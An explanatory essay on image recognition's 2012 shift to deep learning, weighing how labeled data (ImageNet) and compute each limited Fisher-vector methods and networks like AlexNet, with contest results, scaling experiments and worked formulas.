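# Labeled data and compute in image recognition's shift to deep learning

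## What changed in image recognition in 2012, and what is a binding constraint?

Image classification is the task of naming the main object in a photograph from a fixed list of categories, such as "leopard", "strawberry" or "container ship". A program learns the task from labeled images, which are photographs that people have assigned to a category. Researchers then test it on photographs it has never seen. Until 2012, the best programs described images in ways that researchers had designed by hand. That year, a neural network that learned how to describe images from the labeled images beat them by a wide margin, and within two years almost every competitor had switched to the same approach.

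The network needed more than a million labeled images and processors fast enough to train on them, and both had been scarce until shortly before. It is hard to tell which shortage had been holding neural networks back, partly because people use "holding back" to mean several different things.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students released in 2009, after paid online workers had checked the labels. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) put its size at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. From 2010, the organisers ran a yearly contest on a fixed part of it, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, plus at least 100,000 test images. In 2012, each category had 732 to 1,300 training images. The leading contest before it, PASCAL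 VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet's labels were also accurate, with five mistakes in the 1,500 test images that the organisers checked by hand.

Papers on image recognition often report two measures of error. Top-1 error is the share of test images whose true category is not the program's first guess, and top-5 error is the share whose true category is not among its first five. The contest organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things. A program that answers "apple" for a picture of an apple beside a strawberry has not really failed, even if the label is "strawberry". In practice the two measures ranked the entrants identically, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. The error rates below are top-5.

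### Two ways to classify a photograph

The older approach had two stages, and only the second learned from labels. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry, described on ImageNet's results page for that year, is typical. It sampled small patches all over the image at several scales and summarised each patch with hand-designed measurements of its edges and colours. It then pooled the patches into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that records how the image's patches deviate from a statistical model of typical patches. Oxford's entry used two such lists per image, each with about 135,000 numbers. A linear classifier then scored each category by a weighted sum of those numbers, and training on labels set only the weights. Here, "shallow encoding" means a fixed description followed by a simple classifier. Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink listed excellent results even with a linear classifier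 as one of the Fisher vector's advantages. The line between shallow and deep methods is not perfectly sharp, since Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman later stacked Fisher vectors in several layers and came close to the performance of deep networks.

A deep network starts from the raw pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the network that won in 2012, entered as "SuperVision" and now better known as AlexNet. It has eight layers, each of which computes its numbers from the previous layer's output. The first five are convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. The last three combine the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts every weight in the network slightly to reduce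 the error, repeating this for image after image. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took about 90 passes through the training set, over five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs).

So in a deep network the labels shape every layer, including those that replace the hand-designed measurements. Training must therefore use the labels to set many weights, 60 million in AlexNet. AlexNet's developers found that even with 1.2 million training images, the network was prone to overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. They needed several countermeasures to limit it.

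### The results, and how sharp the break was

| Year | Winner | Winner's method | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | shallow encoding | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Fisher vectors | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | deep network | 16.4% | 26.2% |

The winning entry in 2012 had an error rate of 16.4%, which was 9.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Some accounts give the winning error as 15.3%, which makes the gap 10.9 points, but that entry also used training images from the wider ImageNet collection, while the 16.4% entry used only the images that every team had. Chance does not explain a gap this large. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for the winner and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. The network was also ahead in nearly all categories, according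 to ImageNet's own analysis, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

The next three teams, all using Fisher vectors, finished within a percentage point of one another, and none matched the previous year's winning result. The categories had changed between years. The organisers swapped 321 of them in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable because the number of categories and images stayed about the same. Krizhevsky and colleagues also compared their network with earlier methods on the same images. They trained and tested it on the 2010 set, where its error rate was 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best Fisher-vector result that had been published since.

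Most entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and the winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014. The training set had not changed since 2012, so extra labels cannot explain that fall. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error of 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task.

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that has collected cases of sudden technological progress, estimates that the 2012 result was three, four or six years ahead of the previous trend, depending on how one measures error. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. The second drop was nearly four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, achieved in one year, which put the result about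 three years ahead. The estimate rises to four years if one expects the logarithm of the error to fall steadily, and to six if one expects one divided by the error to grow steadily. AI Impacts reasonably prefers these two versions, because reducing error from 50% to 49% is much easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. All three estimates fall short of the ten years it uses as the threshold for a large discontinuity.

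I would not lean on the exact number, and the reason is simple.

The "previous rate" is calculated from two contests, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. If the error had fallen 1.2 points to reach 25.8% in 2011, instead of 2.4 points, the same method would have given a jump of almost seven years of progress rather than three.

### What it means for an input to bind

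The size of the jump doesn't show what caused it, and the people closest to it have credited more than one thing. In a preface to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the networks of the 1980s had lacked both labeled data and computation. In the afterword, they called ImageNet's labels the "essential missing ingredient". Yet in the body of the paper, they named GPU memory and training time as the main limits on the size of their network. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Li as saying that three elements came together: neural networks, big data and GPU computing.

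These statements are compatible. An input can be indispensable without being the one that was most worth increasing at a given moment, and it is the latter that the term "binding constraint" picks out. The binding constraint is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would have reduced error most for a comparable effort. A simple formula makes the idea exact:

$$\text{error} = \frac{A}{C^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

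Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and D is the number of labeled images. The first term is the error due to too little compute, and the second is the error due to too few labels. A and B set the size of the two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly each one shrinks. Multiplying compute by ten divides the first term by 10^a and leaves the second unchanged.

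The numbers in this example are all invented. C and D are multiples of their starting amounts, so both begin at 1. A is 20 percentage points, B is 8 points, and both exponents are 0.3, so a tenfold increase in an input roughly halves its term.

| Invented starting point | Error | With ten times the compute | With ten times the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, D = 1 | 20 + 8 = 28% | 10 + 8 = 18% | 20 + 4 = 24% |
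| C = 100, D = 1 | 5 + 8 = 13% | 2.5 + 8 = 10.5% | 5 + 4 = 9% |

In the first row, compute is the binding constraint, because ten times as much compute removes ten points of error, while ten times as many labels remove four. In the second row, compute has grown a hundredfold and labels are the binding constraint, although the method and the task are the same. With these numbers, the switch happens once compute has grown about twentyfold, so two historians could correctly name different binding constraints if they were describing different years.

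The answer also depends on what counts as "comparable effort." If, in the second row, collecting ten times the labels took as much money and time as buying a hundred times the compute, there would be little reason to call data the constraint. The extra compute would lower the error to about 9.3%, close to the 9% from the extra labels. The formula also assumes that no amount of compute can make up for missing labels. Because it adds the two terms, the error never drops below 8% while D stays at 1. Experiments would have to show whether real networks behave this way.

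### Three meanings of "a data effect"

The formula describes one method at a time, but comparing deep networks with shallow encodings involves two methods, each with its own constants. In that comparison, the claim that "data made the difference" can mean three things.

It may refer to a quantity effect, the fall in error from adding labeled images while the method stays the same. Or it may refer to an interaction effect, the extra fall when one method gains more than another from the same added images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten times the images cut a shallow encoding's error from 40% to 32% and a deep network's from 44% to 22%. The quantity effect is 8 percentage points for the shallow encoding and 22 for the deep network. The interaction effect is the difference, 14 points, which moves the network from second place to first. If both methods had gained 8 points, the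 added data would have helped the shallow encoding just as much, but the network would have stayed in second place.

The contest results cannot measure either effect. The teams behind the 9.8-point gap had the same training images, so the gap compares two methods at only one dataset size. It would look the same whether deep networks were already ahead at 100,000 images or overtook the older methods only at a million. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that vary the number of images.

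A timing effect is the delay, in years, between when the compute a method needs becomes affordable and when a large enough dataset becomes available. It can be zero even when the interaction effect is large. If the dataset had been ready first and researchers had then waited for faster processors, deep networks would still have depended on a million labels, but the labels would not have delayed the shift to deep learning.

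A compute-only model predicts when a capability will arrive based on when enough training compute becomes affordable, assuming that the necessary data will also become available. The 2012 shift in image recognition tests that assumption because deep networks needed a large labeled dataset as well as fast processors, and the dataset existed only because one research group had chosen to build it.

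## Did the older methods improve when given more labeled images?

The older methods did improve with more labeled images, and the size of the improvement depended mainly on how many numbers a method used to describe each image. Sánchez and Perronnin measured this in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* in 2011, a year before AlexNet's win. When they described each image with a Fisher vector of 2,048 numbers, going from 45,000 to 926,000 training photographs improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. With vectors sixteen times as long, the same increase in photographs improved accuracy by 5.3 points.

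### How a Fisher vector describes an image

The computation starts with small patches of the image. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues took 24-by-24-pixel patches every four pixels at five scales, or about 10,000 patches per image. They summarised each patch with a standard local descriptor, SIFT, whose 128 numbers record how strong the edges are in each direction. They then shortened each descriptor to 64 numbers using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the directions in which data vary most.

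The researchers then modeled what patches usually look like, without using labels. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, which is a set of N overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to about a million descriptors from many images. Each cluster has a weight w (roughly its share of all patches), a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. One cluster might correspond to sharp vertical edges and another to smooth areas such as sky.

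The program then compares a new image with the model. For each patch t and each Gaussian i, it calculates γ_t(i), the probability that the patch belongs to that cluster. Over all T patches in the image, it computes two statistics per Gaussian:

$$G_{\mu,i} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_i}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(i)\,\frac{x_t-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

$$G_{\sigma,i} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{2w_i}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(i)\left[\frac{(x_t-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}-1\right]$$

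Here x_t is the descriptor of patch t. The first statistic measures how far the image's patches lie from the centre of the cluster, and in which direction. The second measures whether they are more or less spread out than usual. Both are gradients, so they give the direction in which the model's mean and standard deviation would have to move to fit this image better.

In an invented example, each descriptor is a single number, the model is one Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and an image has three patches with values 12, 12 and 14. The patches lie 1, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the first statistic is 1.33. The second is 0.71, which is positive because these patches are further from the mean than typical ones. Both statistics would be zero for an image whose patches followed the model exactly.

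Each statistic has as many entries as the descriptor, so D-dimensional descriptors and N Gaussians give 2DN numbers. To keep some information about where things are, the program can repeat the calculation for R regions, such as the whole image and its top, middle and bottom thirds, and join the results into a list of 2DNR numbers. With 64-dimensional descriptors, 256 Gaussians and one region, the list has 32,768 numbers.

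The program then replaces each number with its square root, keeping the sign, and rescales the whole vector to length one. Sánchez and colleagues found that these two adjustments together raised accuracy on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark from 49.6% to 59.6%, with no additional images.

Since labels train only the linear classifier, more labeled images can improve its weights but cannot change what the vector measures. This limit remains even though the classifier has about 524 million weights (524,288 numbers per image times 1,000 categories), nearly nine times as many as AlexNet, because each weight only multiplies one fixed measurement. If distinguishing two dog breeds requires a measurement that the vector doesn't contain, more pictures of dogs won't add it.

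### The same photographs, with short and long vectors

For their main test of dataset size, Sánchez and Perronnin downloaded nearly a million photographs from 18 groups on the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had pooled pictures of cars, dogs, boats and so on. They used group membership as a weak label, meaning one taken from web signals without an annotator checking each image. They tested their classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and removed any test images from the Flickr training set.

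They measured accuracy by average precision. For each category, the program ranks the test images by score, and average precision is high when the images that contain the object come first. A perfect ranking scores 100%. The figures in this table are averages over the 18 categories. The middle row follows from the gains Sánchez and Perronnin reported.

| Training photographs | 2,048 numbers per image (16 Gaussians) | 32,768 numbers per image (256 Gaussians) |
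|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 35.1% | 39.9% |
| 45,000 | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| 926,000 | 44.5% | 55.7% |

Between 1,800 and 45,000 photographs, the short vector gained about 6.3 points per tenfold increase in data and the long one about 7.5, so they benefited almost equally. Between 45,000 and 926,000, the short vector's rate fell to about 0.5 points, while the long one's fell only to about 4. The interaction effect over this last step was 4.7 points, between two hand-designed encodings that differed only in the number of Gaussians.

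A classifier that uses a short vector has few weights to set, and a few tens of thousands of images are enough to set them well. After that, the remaining errors come from what the vector leaves out. A long vector holds more detail, but the classifier then has more weights and needs more images to set them well.

The rate of 4 points per tenfold increase is probably an underestimate. The categories ranged from 136,000 photographs of cars to 2,800 of dining tables. Since the 45,000-photograph set already allowed up to 2,500 per category, the last step gave the dining-table classifier almost no new examples. That category still counts as much in the average as cars. Mistakes in the weak labels may also have lowered the results. Even so, the improvement was slow. At that rate, another ten points would have required nearly 300 million photographs.

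Sánchez and Perronnin also varied the number of categories, using the 2010 ImageNet contest. Moving from 16 to 256 Gaussians cut top-5 error from 2.5% to 1.8% with 10 categories, and from 67.3% to 53.8% with all 1,000. They took the larger drop with 1,000 categories, 13.5 points compared with 0.7, as further evidence that long vectors matter more on large datasets.

This second result is weaker evidence than it appears. With ten categories, five random guesses include the right answer half the time, and the error was already so low that little could be removed. The longer vector removed 28% of the error with 10 categories and 20% with 1,000, so the ordering reverses when the gain is measured as a proportion of the error. Adding categories also makes the task harder, while the number of images per category stays the same. The Flickr experiment is better evidence because the task stayed fixed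 and only the number of photographs changed.

### Storage, compression and computing time

If long vectors make better use of data, even longer ones might help more, but storing them was a problem in 2011. At four bytes per number, a vector of 524,000 numbers takes about 2 MB. The images of the 2010 contest would have taken about 2.8 TB, and all of ImageNet about 23 TB. Adding a second type of descriptor, for colour, would have doubled both figures.

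Reading the data was as much of an obstacle as storing it, because training a linear classifier involves going through the images repeatedly. Sánchez and Perronnin had a machine with 16 processing units, but with uncompressed vectors of 262,144 numbers, only about one unit was busy while the others waited for data from the disk. They could not train classifiers on these vectors in a reasonable time.

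The first of the two methods tested for shrinking the vectors, called a hash kernel, adds groups of entries together. Shortening the vector eightfold this way lowered average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 58.3% to 55.2%. That was no better than leaving out the image regions, which gives a vector of the same length and scored 55.3%.

The second way, product quantization, keeps all the entries but stores them less precisely. It cuts the vector into groups of eight numbers, finds 256 typical patterns for each group, and replaces each group with the index of the nearest pattern, which reduces 32 bytes to one. Average precision fell only from 58.3% to 57.3%. If no patch in the image belongs to a Gaussian, all of that Gaussian's entries are zero, so a single bit can represent them. Together the two steps reduced storage about 64-fold. The contest's training set shrank from 1.2 TB to 20 GB and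 fitted in the machine's memory. With the data in memory, all 16 processing units could work at once, and training the 1,000 classifiers took about five and a half hours.

Compression made it possible to use much longer vectors on the 2010 contest images, and the error fell accordingly:

| Set-up | Numbers per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patches, 256 Gaussians, one region, uncompressed | 32,768 | 53.8% |
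| The same with eight regions, compressed 64-fold | 262,144 | 43.9% |
| 10,000 patches, 1,024 Gaussians, four regions, longer training | about 524,000 | 32.1% |
| The same plus a second vector for colour | about 1,048,000 | 25.7% |

The error of Fisher vectors more than halved without any new labeled images. Most of that improvement came from using more memory and processor time on each image. At this dataset size, memory and computing had therefore limited Fisher vectors more than a lack of labels had.

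Once compression had eased the memory problem, lengthening the vectors soon brought little further improvement. In their later paper, Sánchez and colleagues combined edge and colour descriptors and got an error of 35.8% with vectors of about 4,000 numbers and 26.9% with about 65,000. The million-number vectors in the last row of the table, sixteen times as long, reached 25.7%, only 1.2 points lower. The two papers trained their classifiers somewhat differently, so the last comparison is rough, but the slowdown is too large for that difference to explain.

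The long vectors may have needed more images than the contest's 1.26 million before their extra detail became useful, or the patch descriptors may have held little more useful information. The Flickr experiment gives some support to the first explanation, since results with a vector of 32,768 numbers were still improving at 926,000 photographs. The second remains possible because nobody in these experiments trained million-number vectors on ten or a hundred times as many images.

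The processor time was considerable but manageable. In *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink (2010) reported that their 2010 contest entry took 1,140 processor-hours for one type of descriptor, or about four days on one 16-processor machine. Training the classifiers took 960 of those hours. They noted that a tenth as many training iterations would have done about as well, which would have brought the total below 300 hours. Training took a much smaller share of the time on small datasets. On PASCAL VOC 2007, with about 10,000 images, the whole process took two hours on one processor, with 90% of that time spent computing and encoding the descriptors and 2% spent learning from the labels.

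### Object detectors that levelled off

The best-known evidence that older methods stopped benefiting from more data comes from object detection, where a program must also draw a box around each object it finds. *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) studies a template built on HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which divides a window of the image into cells and records the edge directions in each cell as numbers. A linear classifier trained on these numbers works like a stencil of where the edges of an object, such as a bus, should be, and the program slides it across the image at different sizes. Because a bus looks different from the front and from the side, detectors often use several templates and take the highest score.

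Zhu and colleagues collected 50,772 images with 81,075 marked objects for 11 of the PASCAL categories, more than ten times the official training set. At first, additional data sometimes made their detectors worse, because detector software normally used the same penalty for complicated templates regardless of dataset size. As the number of examples grew, the training errors outweighed the penalty, and the template overfitted. Choosing a new penalty strength for each dataset size solved this. The researchers suspected that other standard detectors had the same problem, so some reports that older methods could not use more data may only reflect poor tuning.

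With the setting corrected, performance kept improving with more data, but it slowed enough that it appeared to level off at about 100 examples per template and about ten templates. When Zhu and colleagues plotted the same results against the logarithm of the number of examples, the curves kept rising in nearly straight lines, with each further gain needing several times as much data as the previous one. They calculated that even motorbikes, the category with the steepest curve, would need about 10^12 examples to reach an average precision of 95%.

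Either the HOG measurements or the way the templates used them could have caused this slow progress. Any set of measurements limits accuracy, no matter how much data is available. Nobody can calculate that limit directly, but if another method does better with the same measurements, the limit must be higher than the first method's score. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried part models, which build a template from smaller pieces that can move relative to one another. A part model can use the same piece in many templates and recognise arrangements that never appeared in the training images.

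On faces, rigid templates reached 76% with 900 training examples, while the best part model reached 91% with fewer than 200. The researchers extrapolated that rigid templates would need about 10^10 examples to match it. Both models used HOG features, so HOG did not limit the rigid templates to 76%. But the 15-point gap exaggerates the benefit of movable parts, because annotators had marked landmarks on each face for the best part model, so its labels contained much more information. A standard part model without the landmarks reached 79%. On buses, which had no landmark labels, part models scored 63% to 64%, and rigid templates scored 56%.

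Part models level off too unless they are given more components. Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015), in *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, trained a standard part model on increasing shares of a set of 25,774 cars and 12,407 horses. With four components, each covering one view of the object, the model's average precision was only 1% better when trained on all the cars than on a third of them. With 16 components for cars and 10 for horses, it improved steadily on the full set, but with 30 it overfitted and did worse than with four.

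The other detector trained a separate template for every example, so its capacity grew with the data. Its average precision kept rising across the whole range, and the share of objects it found rose by more than 20%. It was still much weaker than the part model. At its full size it scored 52.7% on cars and 40% on horses, while the part model with its best number of components scored 69.1% and 64.6%. Its average precision rose faster than the part model's but started so much lower that 25,000 examples were not enough to close the gap.

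Running a model with one template per training example took about ten minutes for each test image. Modolo and colleagues cut that to about one minute, with no loss of accuracy, by using the whole scene to predict which templates were worth trying. As with Fisher vectors, using more labeled images required a larger model, which became practical only after someone found a way to run it efficiently.

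### Could fixed features use more data?

Classifiers built on fixed features can benefit from large datasets. Before the experiments with vector length, Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) trained Fisher-vector classifiers on hundreds of thousands of photographs from ImageNet and Flickr groups. The classifiers trained on Flickr groups did surprisingly well, and combining them with classifiers trained on carefully annotated images improved the results.

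In the 2010 PASCAL competition, the system built by Sánchez and colleagues had an average precision of 61.2% when trained only on the official images, according to their contest slides. Adding classifiers trained on a million Flickr photographs raised it to 68.3%. The official collection had fewer than 20,000 images, including test images, so the Flickr photographs increased the training data at least fiftyfold. The gain was therefore at most about 4 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the rate for long vectors in the later Flickr experiment.

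In the same competition, the winning team scored 73.8% using only the official images, so a better method helped more than adding a million weakly labeled photographs. The square-root and rescaling steps added ten points on PASCAL VOC 2007. At 4 points per tenfold increase in images, matching that gain with data alone would have required about 300 times as many images. For researchers working on shallow encodings around 2010, improving the encoding was usually a better use of time than collecting labels.

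Fisher vectors improved much faster with added images when images were scarce. Sánchez and colleagues tested them on SUN 397, a collection of scenes in 397 categories, where going from 5 to 50 training images per category raised top-1 accuracy from 21.1% to 47.2%. On Caltech-256, a collection of objects in 256 categories, going from 15 to 60 images per category raised accuracy from 41.0% to 57.3%. The strongest published competitor on Caltech-256, a deep architecture with three layers, went from 40.5% to 55.2%. The deep architecture therefore gained slightly less from added data than Fisher vectors did, at least with no more than about 15,000 training images.

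Another way to enlarge a training set is to add altered copies of its images. When Sánchez and colleagues compared their results with AlexNet's on the 2010 contest images, they pointed out that AlexNet had trained on randomly cropped copies and copies with altered lighting, while their own system had not. Altered copies might have helped Fisher vectors too, though they would have required more computing. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the altered copies, even though both methods had the same labels.

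A more radical change was to let labels shape part of the image description. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did this in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* by stacking two Fisher-vector stages. The first stage computes Fisher vectors for many small overlapping regions instead of one for the whole image. Keeping thousands of such long vectors per image would be impractical, so the program compresses each one with a projection trained on labels to preserve the information that best separates the categories. It then joins the results from neighbouring regions and feeds them into the second stage, which covers the whole image. Finally, a linear classifier classifies the image.

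The added layer lets the system represent combinations of patches, which an ordinary Fisher vector loses when it averages over the image. Simonyan and colleagues report that the system performed significantly better than standard Fisher vectors and approached the performance of deep convolutional networks, while taking less computing to train. Combining it with a convolutional network improved accuracy further, so each captured information that the other missed.

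This shows that SIFT descriptors still held information that shallow encodings had not used. It is a weaker defence of fixed features, because the improved system's features were no longer entirely fixed. The system was still closer to the old approach than to AlexNet. A NIPS reviewer of the paper called the architecture "predominantly hand-designed", with relatively few learned parameters compared with convolutional networks. The patch descriptors stayed the same however many labeled images the system received, and labels affected only the projection above them and the final classifier.

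## How many labeled images did deep networks need to beat the older methods?

The number depends on the network. One built like AlexNet lost heavily to Fisher vectors when both had about 15,000 training photographs. AlexNet itself won with 1.2 million, so the crossover for that design probably lies in between. Networks from a few years later needed far fewer images, and on one benchmark of everyday photographs most of them were ahead with about 5,000.

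### AlexNet's design on small collections

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested a slightly modified AlexNet on Caltech-256, one of the collections that Sánchez and colleagues had used for Fisher vectors. They trained one version from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the Caltech photographs. They trained the other on ImageNet first, a step called pretraining, then kept its first seven layers fixed and used the Caltech photographs only to train a new final layer.

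The table gives top-1 accuracy. The Fisher-vector column comes from Sánchez and colleagues.

| Photographs per category | Total | Fisher vectors | Network from scratch | Network pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,840 | 41.0% | 9.0% | 65.7% |
| 30 | 7,680 | 49.4% | 22.5% | 70.6% |
| 45 | 11,520 | 54.3% | 31.2% | 72.7% |
| 60 | 15,360 | 57.3% | 38.8% | 74.2% |

With 15 photographs per category, the network trained from scratch was 32 points behind Fisher vectors. Quadrupling the data to 60 per category narrowed the gap by 13.5 points, to 18.5. Part of that narrowing was due to the network's low initial accuracy, which left it more room to improve. The three-layer architecture had less room because it started at 40.5%, and it gained slightly less than Fisher vectors over the same range.

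The last doubling, from 30 to 60 photographs per category, narrowed the gap by 8.4 points. If each further doubling had narrowed it by the same amount, the network would have caught up at about 275 photographs per category, or 70,000 in total. This is a rough guess from two data points, and Caltech-256 has only 30,607 photographs, too few to check it.

With the same 60 Caltech photographs per category, the network pretrained on ImageNet scored 35.4 points higher than the one trained from scratch. With six photographs per category, it beat the best method Zeiler and Fergus knew of, which had used 60. They had found 243 photographs in both Caltech-256 and ImageNet, removed them from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network, so it had not simply memorised test images.

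The design could therefore describe the Caltech photographs well, but 15,000 labeled images were too few to train it to do so. Pretraining also added a great deal of computing, but more computing alone would probably not have helped, because a large network that makes more passes through 15,000 photographs mostly learns details peculiar to those photographs.

Zeiler and Fergus also measured which layers of the network produced the benefit, by training a linear classifier on the output of individual layers. On Caltech-256 with 60 photographs per category, accuracy was 24.6% using the first layer's output, 51.3% using the fourth's, 65.6% using the fifth's and 71.7% using the seventh's. Fisher vectors, which are hand-designed, gave 57.3%, so the early layers were no better even after training on more than a million labels. The advantage came from the later layers, which combine simple patterns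 into more complex ones.

Even a pretrained network did not always win. Zeiler and Fergus's network averaged 79.0% on the 2012 PASCAL contest, against 82.2% for the leading entry. PASCAL photographs often show several objects, but their network could name only one per image.

### Later networks on equally small collections

The from-scratch results above probably understate how well deep networks could do. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on several small benchmarks. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015 with only 24 million weights, fewer than half as many as AlexNet. For the last column, they first trained the network on ImageNet's labels and then adjusted all its weights on the benchmark.

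| Benchmark | Training photographs | Older method | ResNet-50 from scratch | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | about 3,000 | 84.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 (everyday scenes) | about 5,000 | 63.9% | 67.3% | 85.0% |
| SUN 397 (types of place) | about 20,000 | 47.2% | 53.6% | 64.3% |

The older results on VOC 2007 and SUN 397 come from Fisher vectors, and the one on Caltech-101 is the best that Zeiler and Fergus listed. The VOC figures are average precision, and the others are accuracy. On VOC 2007, Sánchez and colleagues list two other older methods that scored higher than theirs, at 64.0% and 66.7%, though the second also used the photographs' tags. ResNet-50 beat both. On Caltech-101, Zeiler and Fergus's network reached 46.5% when trained from scratch with the same number of photographs, 26 points less than ResNet-50.

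ResNet-50's results were fairly typical. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) reports results for twelve networks trained from scratch on the same benchmarks. On VOC 2007 they scored between 61.6% and 70.9%, and ten of the twelve beat the Fisher vector's 63.9%. All twelve beat it on SUN 397. On Caltech-101 the best network reached 77.0%, still well below the older methods. These later networks seem to need a few thousand labeled images to beat the older methods on ordinary photographs, though the exact number depends on the task.

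These results took a lot of computing for such small datasets. Chen and colleagues trained each network for 40,000 steps of 256 images, or about 10 million image presentations, and chose the settings from a grid of 56 combinations. Trying the whole grid would take about 570 million presentations for a single benchmark, compared with 108 million for AlexNet's 90 passes through 1.2 million images.

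ImageNet's labels also influenced networks that never trained on them, because researchers had chosen those networks' designs largely for how well they did on ImageNet. A designer in 2010 with only 5,000 labeled photographs would have had no good way to tell that ResNet-50 was better than dozens of alternatives.

### One percent and ten percent of ImageNet

On ImageNet itself, Chen and colleagues list results for a ResNet-50 trained with only part of the labels, about 13 or 128 images for each of the 1,000 categories. Another team had produced these baseline results with an intensive search for good settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the errors. The next table compares these results with the older ones on the full training set.

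| Method | Labeled training images | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 13,000 (1%) | 74.6% |
| Fisher vectors | about 1.2 million (all) | 45.7% |
| ResNet-50 | about 128,000 (10%) | 43.6% |
| AlexNet | about 1.2 million (all) | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50 | about 1.28 million (all) | 23.5% |

With a tenth of the labels, ResNet-50 had a slightly lower top-1 error than Fisher vectors with all of them. Its lead on top-5 error was larger, at 19.6% against 25.7%. With a hundredth of the labels, its top-5 error was far higher, at 51.6%. A straight line between the two ResNet-50 results on a logarithmic scale reaches the Fisher vectors' error at about 80,000 images for top-5 and 110,000 for top-1. The comparison is slightly inexact because the Fisher vector and AlexNet figures come from the 2010 contest images and the ResNet figures from the 2012 ones. But the Fisher-vector runner-up in 2012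 had a top-5 error of 26.2%, so using the 2012 result would hardly change the estimate.

If both methods were trained on the same number of images, deep networks would overtake Fisher vectors with even fewer images, because Fisher vectors would also do worse with 100,000 than with 1.2 million.

None of this applies directly to 2012, because ResNet-50 is a later and better method that overtakes the older methods with fewer labels than AlexNet would have needed. The same logarithmic estimate suggests that ResNet-50 can match AlexNet's error with about a fifth of the labels. Deep networks therefore needed fewer labels as they improved, so a measurement made in 2020 would underestimate how much the early networks depended on a large dataset.

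### How close AlexNet came to losing

AlexNet and Fisher vectors had the same 1.2 million labeled images from the 2010 contest, and AlexNet's top-1 error was 8.2 points lower. But that many labels did not guarantee a win for a deep network. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reports that an earlier version of the network, with five convolutional layers, had a top-1 error of 48.6% after training on the same images, worse than the Fisher vectors' 45.7% and the contest winner's 47.2%.

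The error fell to 42.4% mainly because of a technique called dropout. At each training step, the program switches off a random half of the units in a layer, so each unit has to learn something useful that doesn't depend on particular other units being present. When the trained network classifies new images, all the units are active and the program halves their outputs to compensate. The networks with and without dropout also differed somewhat in their top layers, so dropout may not account for the whole 6.2-point improvement.

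Overfitting was a serious problem because the labels contained little information compared with the size of the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits. The 1.2 million labels therefore supply about 12 million bits, or about a fifth of a bit for each of AlexNet's 60 million weights.

Krizhevsky and colleagues' other main way to reduce overfitting was to train on altered copies of the images. They shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224-by-224 squares cut from it, half of them mirrored. This gives 2,048 versions of every image. These versions are so similar that they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, but Krizhevsky and colleagues say that without them they would have had to use much smaller networks. They also shifted the colours to imitate changes in lighting, which reduced top-1 error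 by more than one percentage point. The computer's main processor prepared the copies while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so this added no training time.

Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so the team was in effect using more computation to get more out of its labels. The two-term error formula rules out such an exchange, but the formula was wrong for AlexNet, at least within a modest range.

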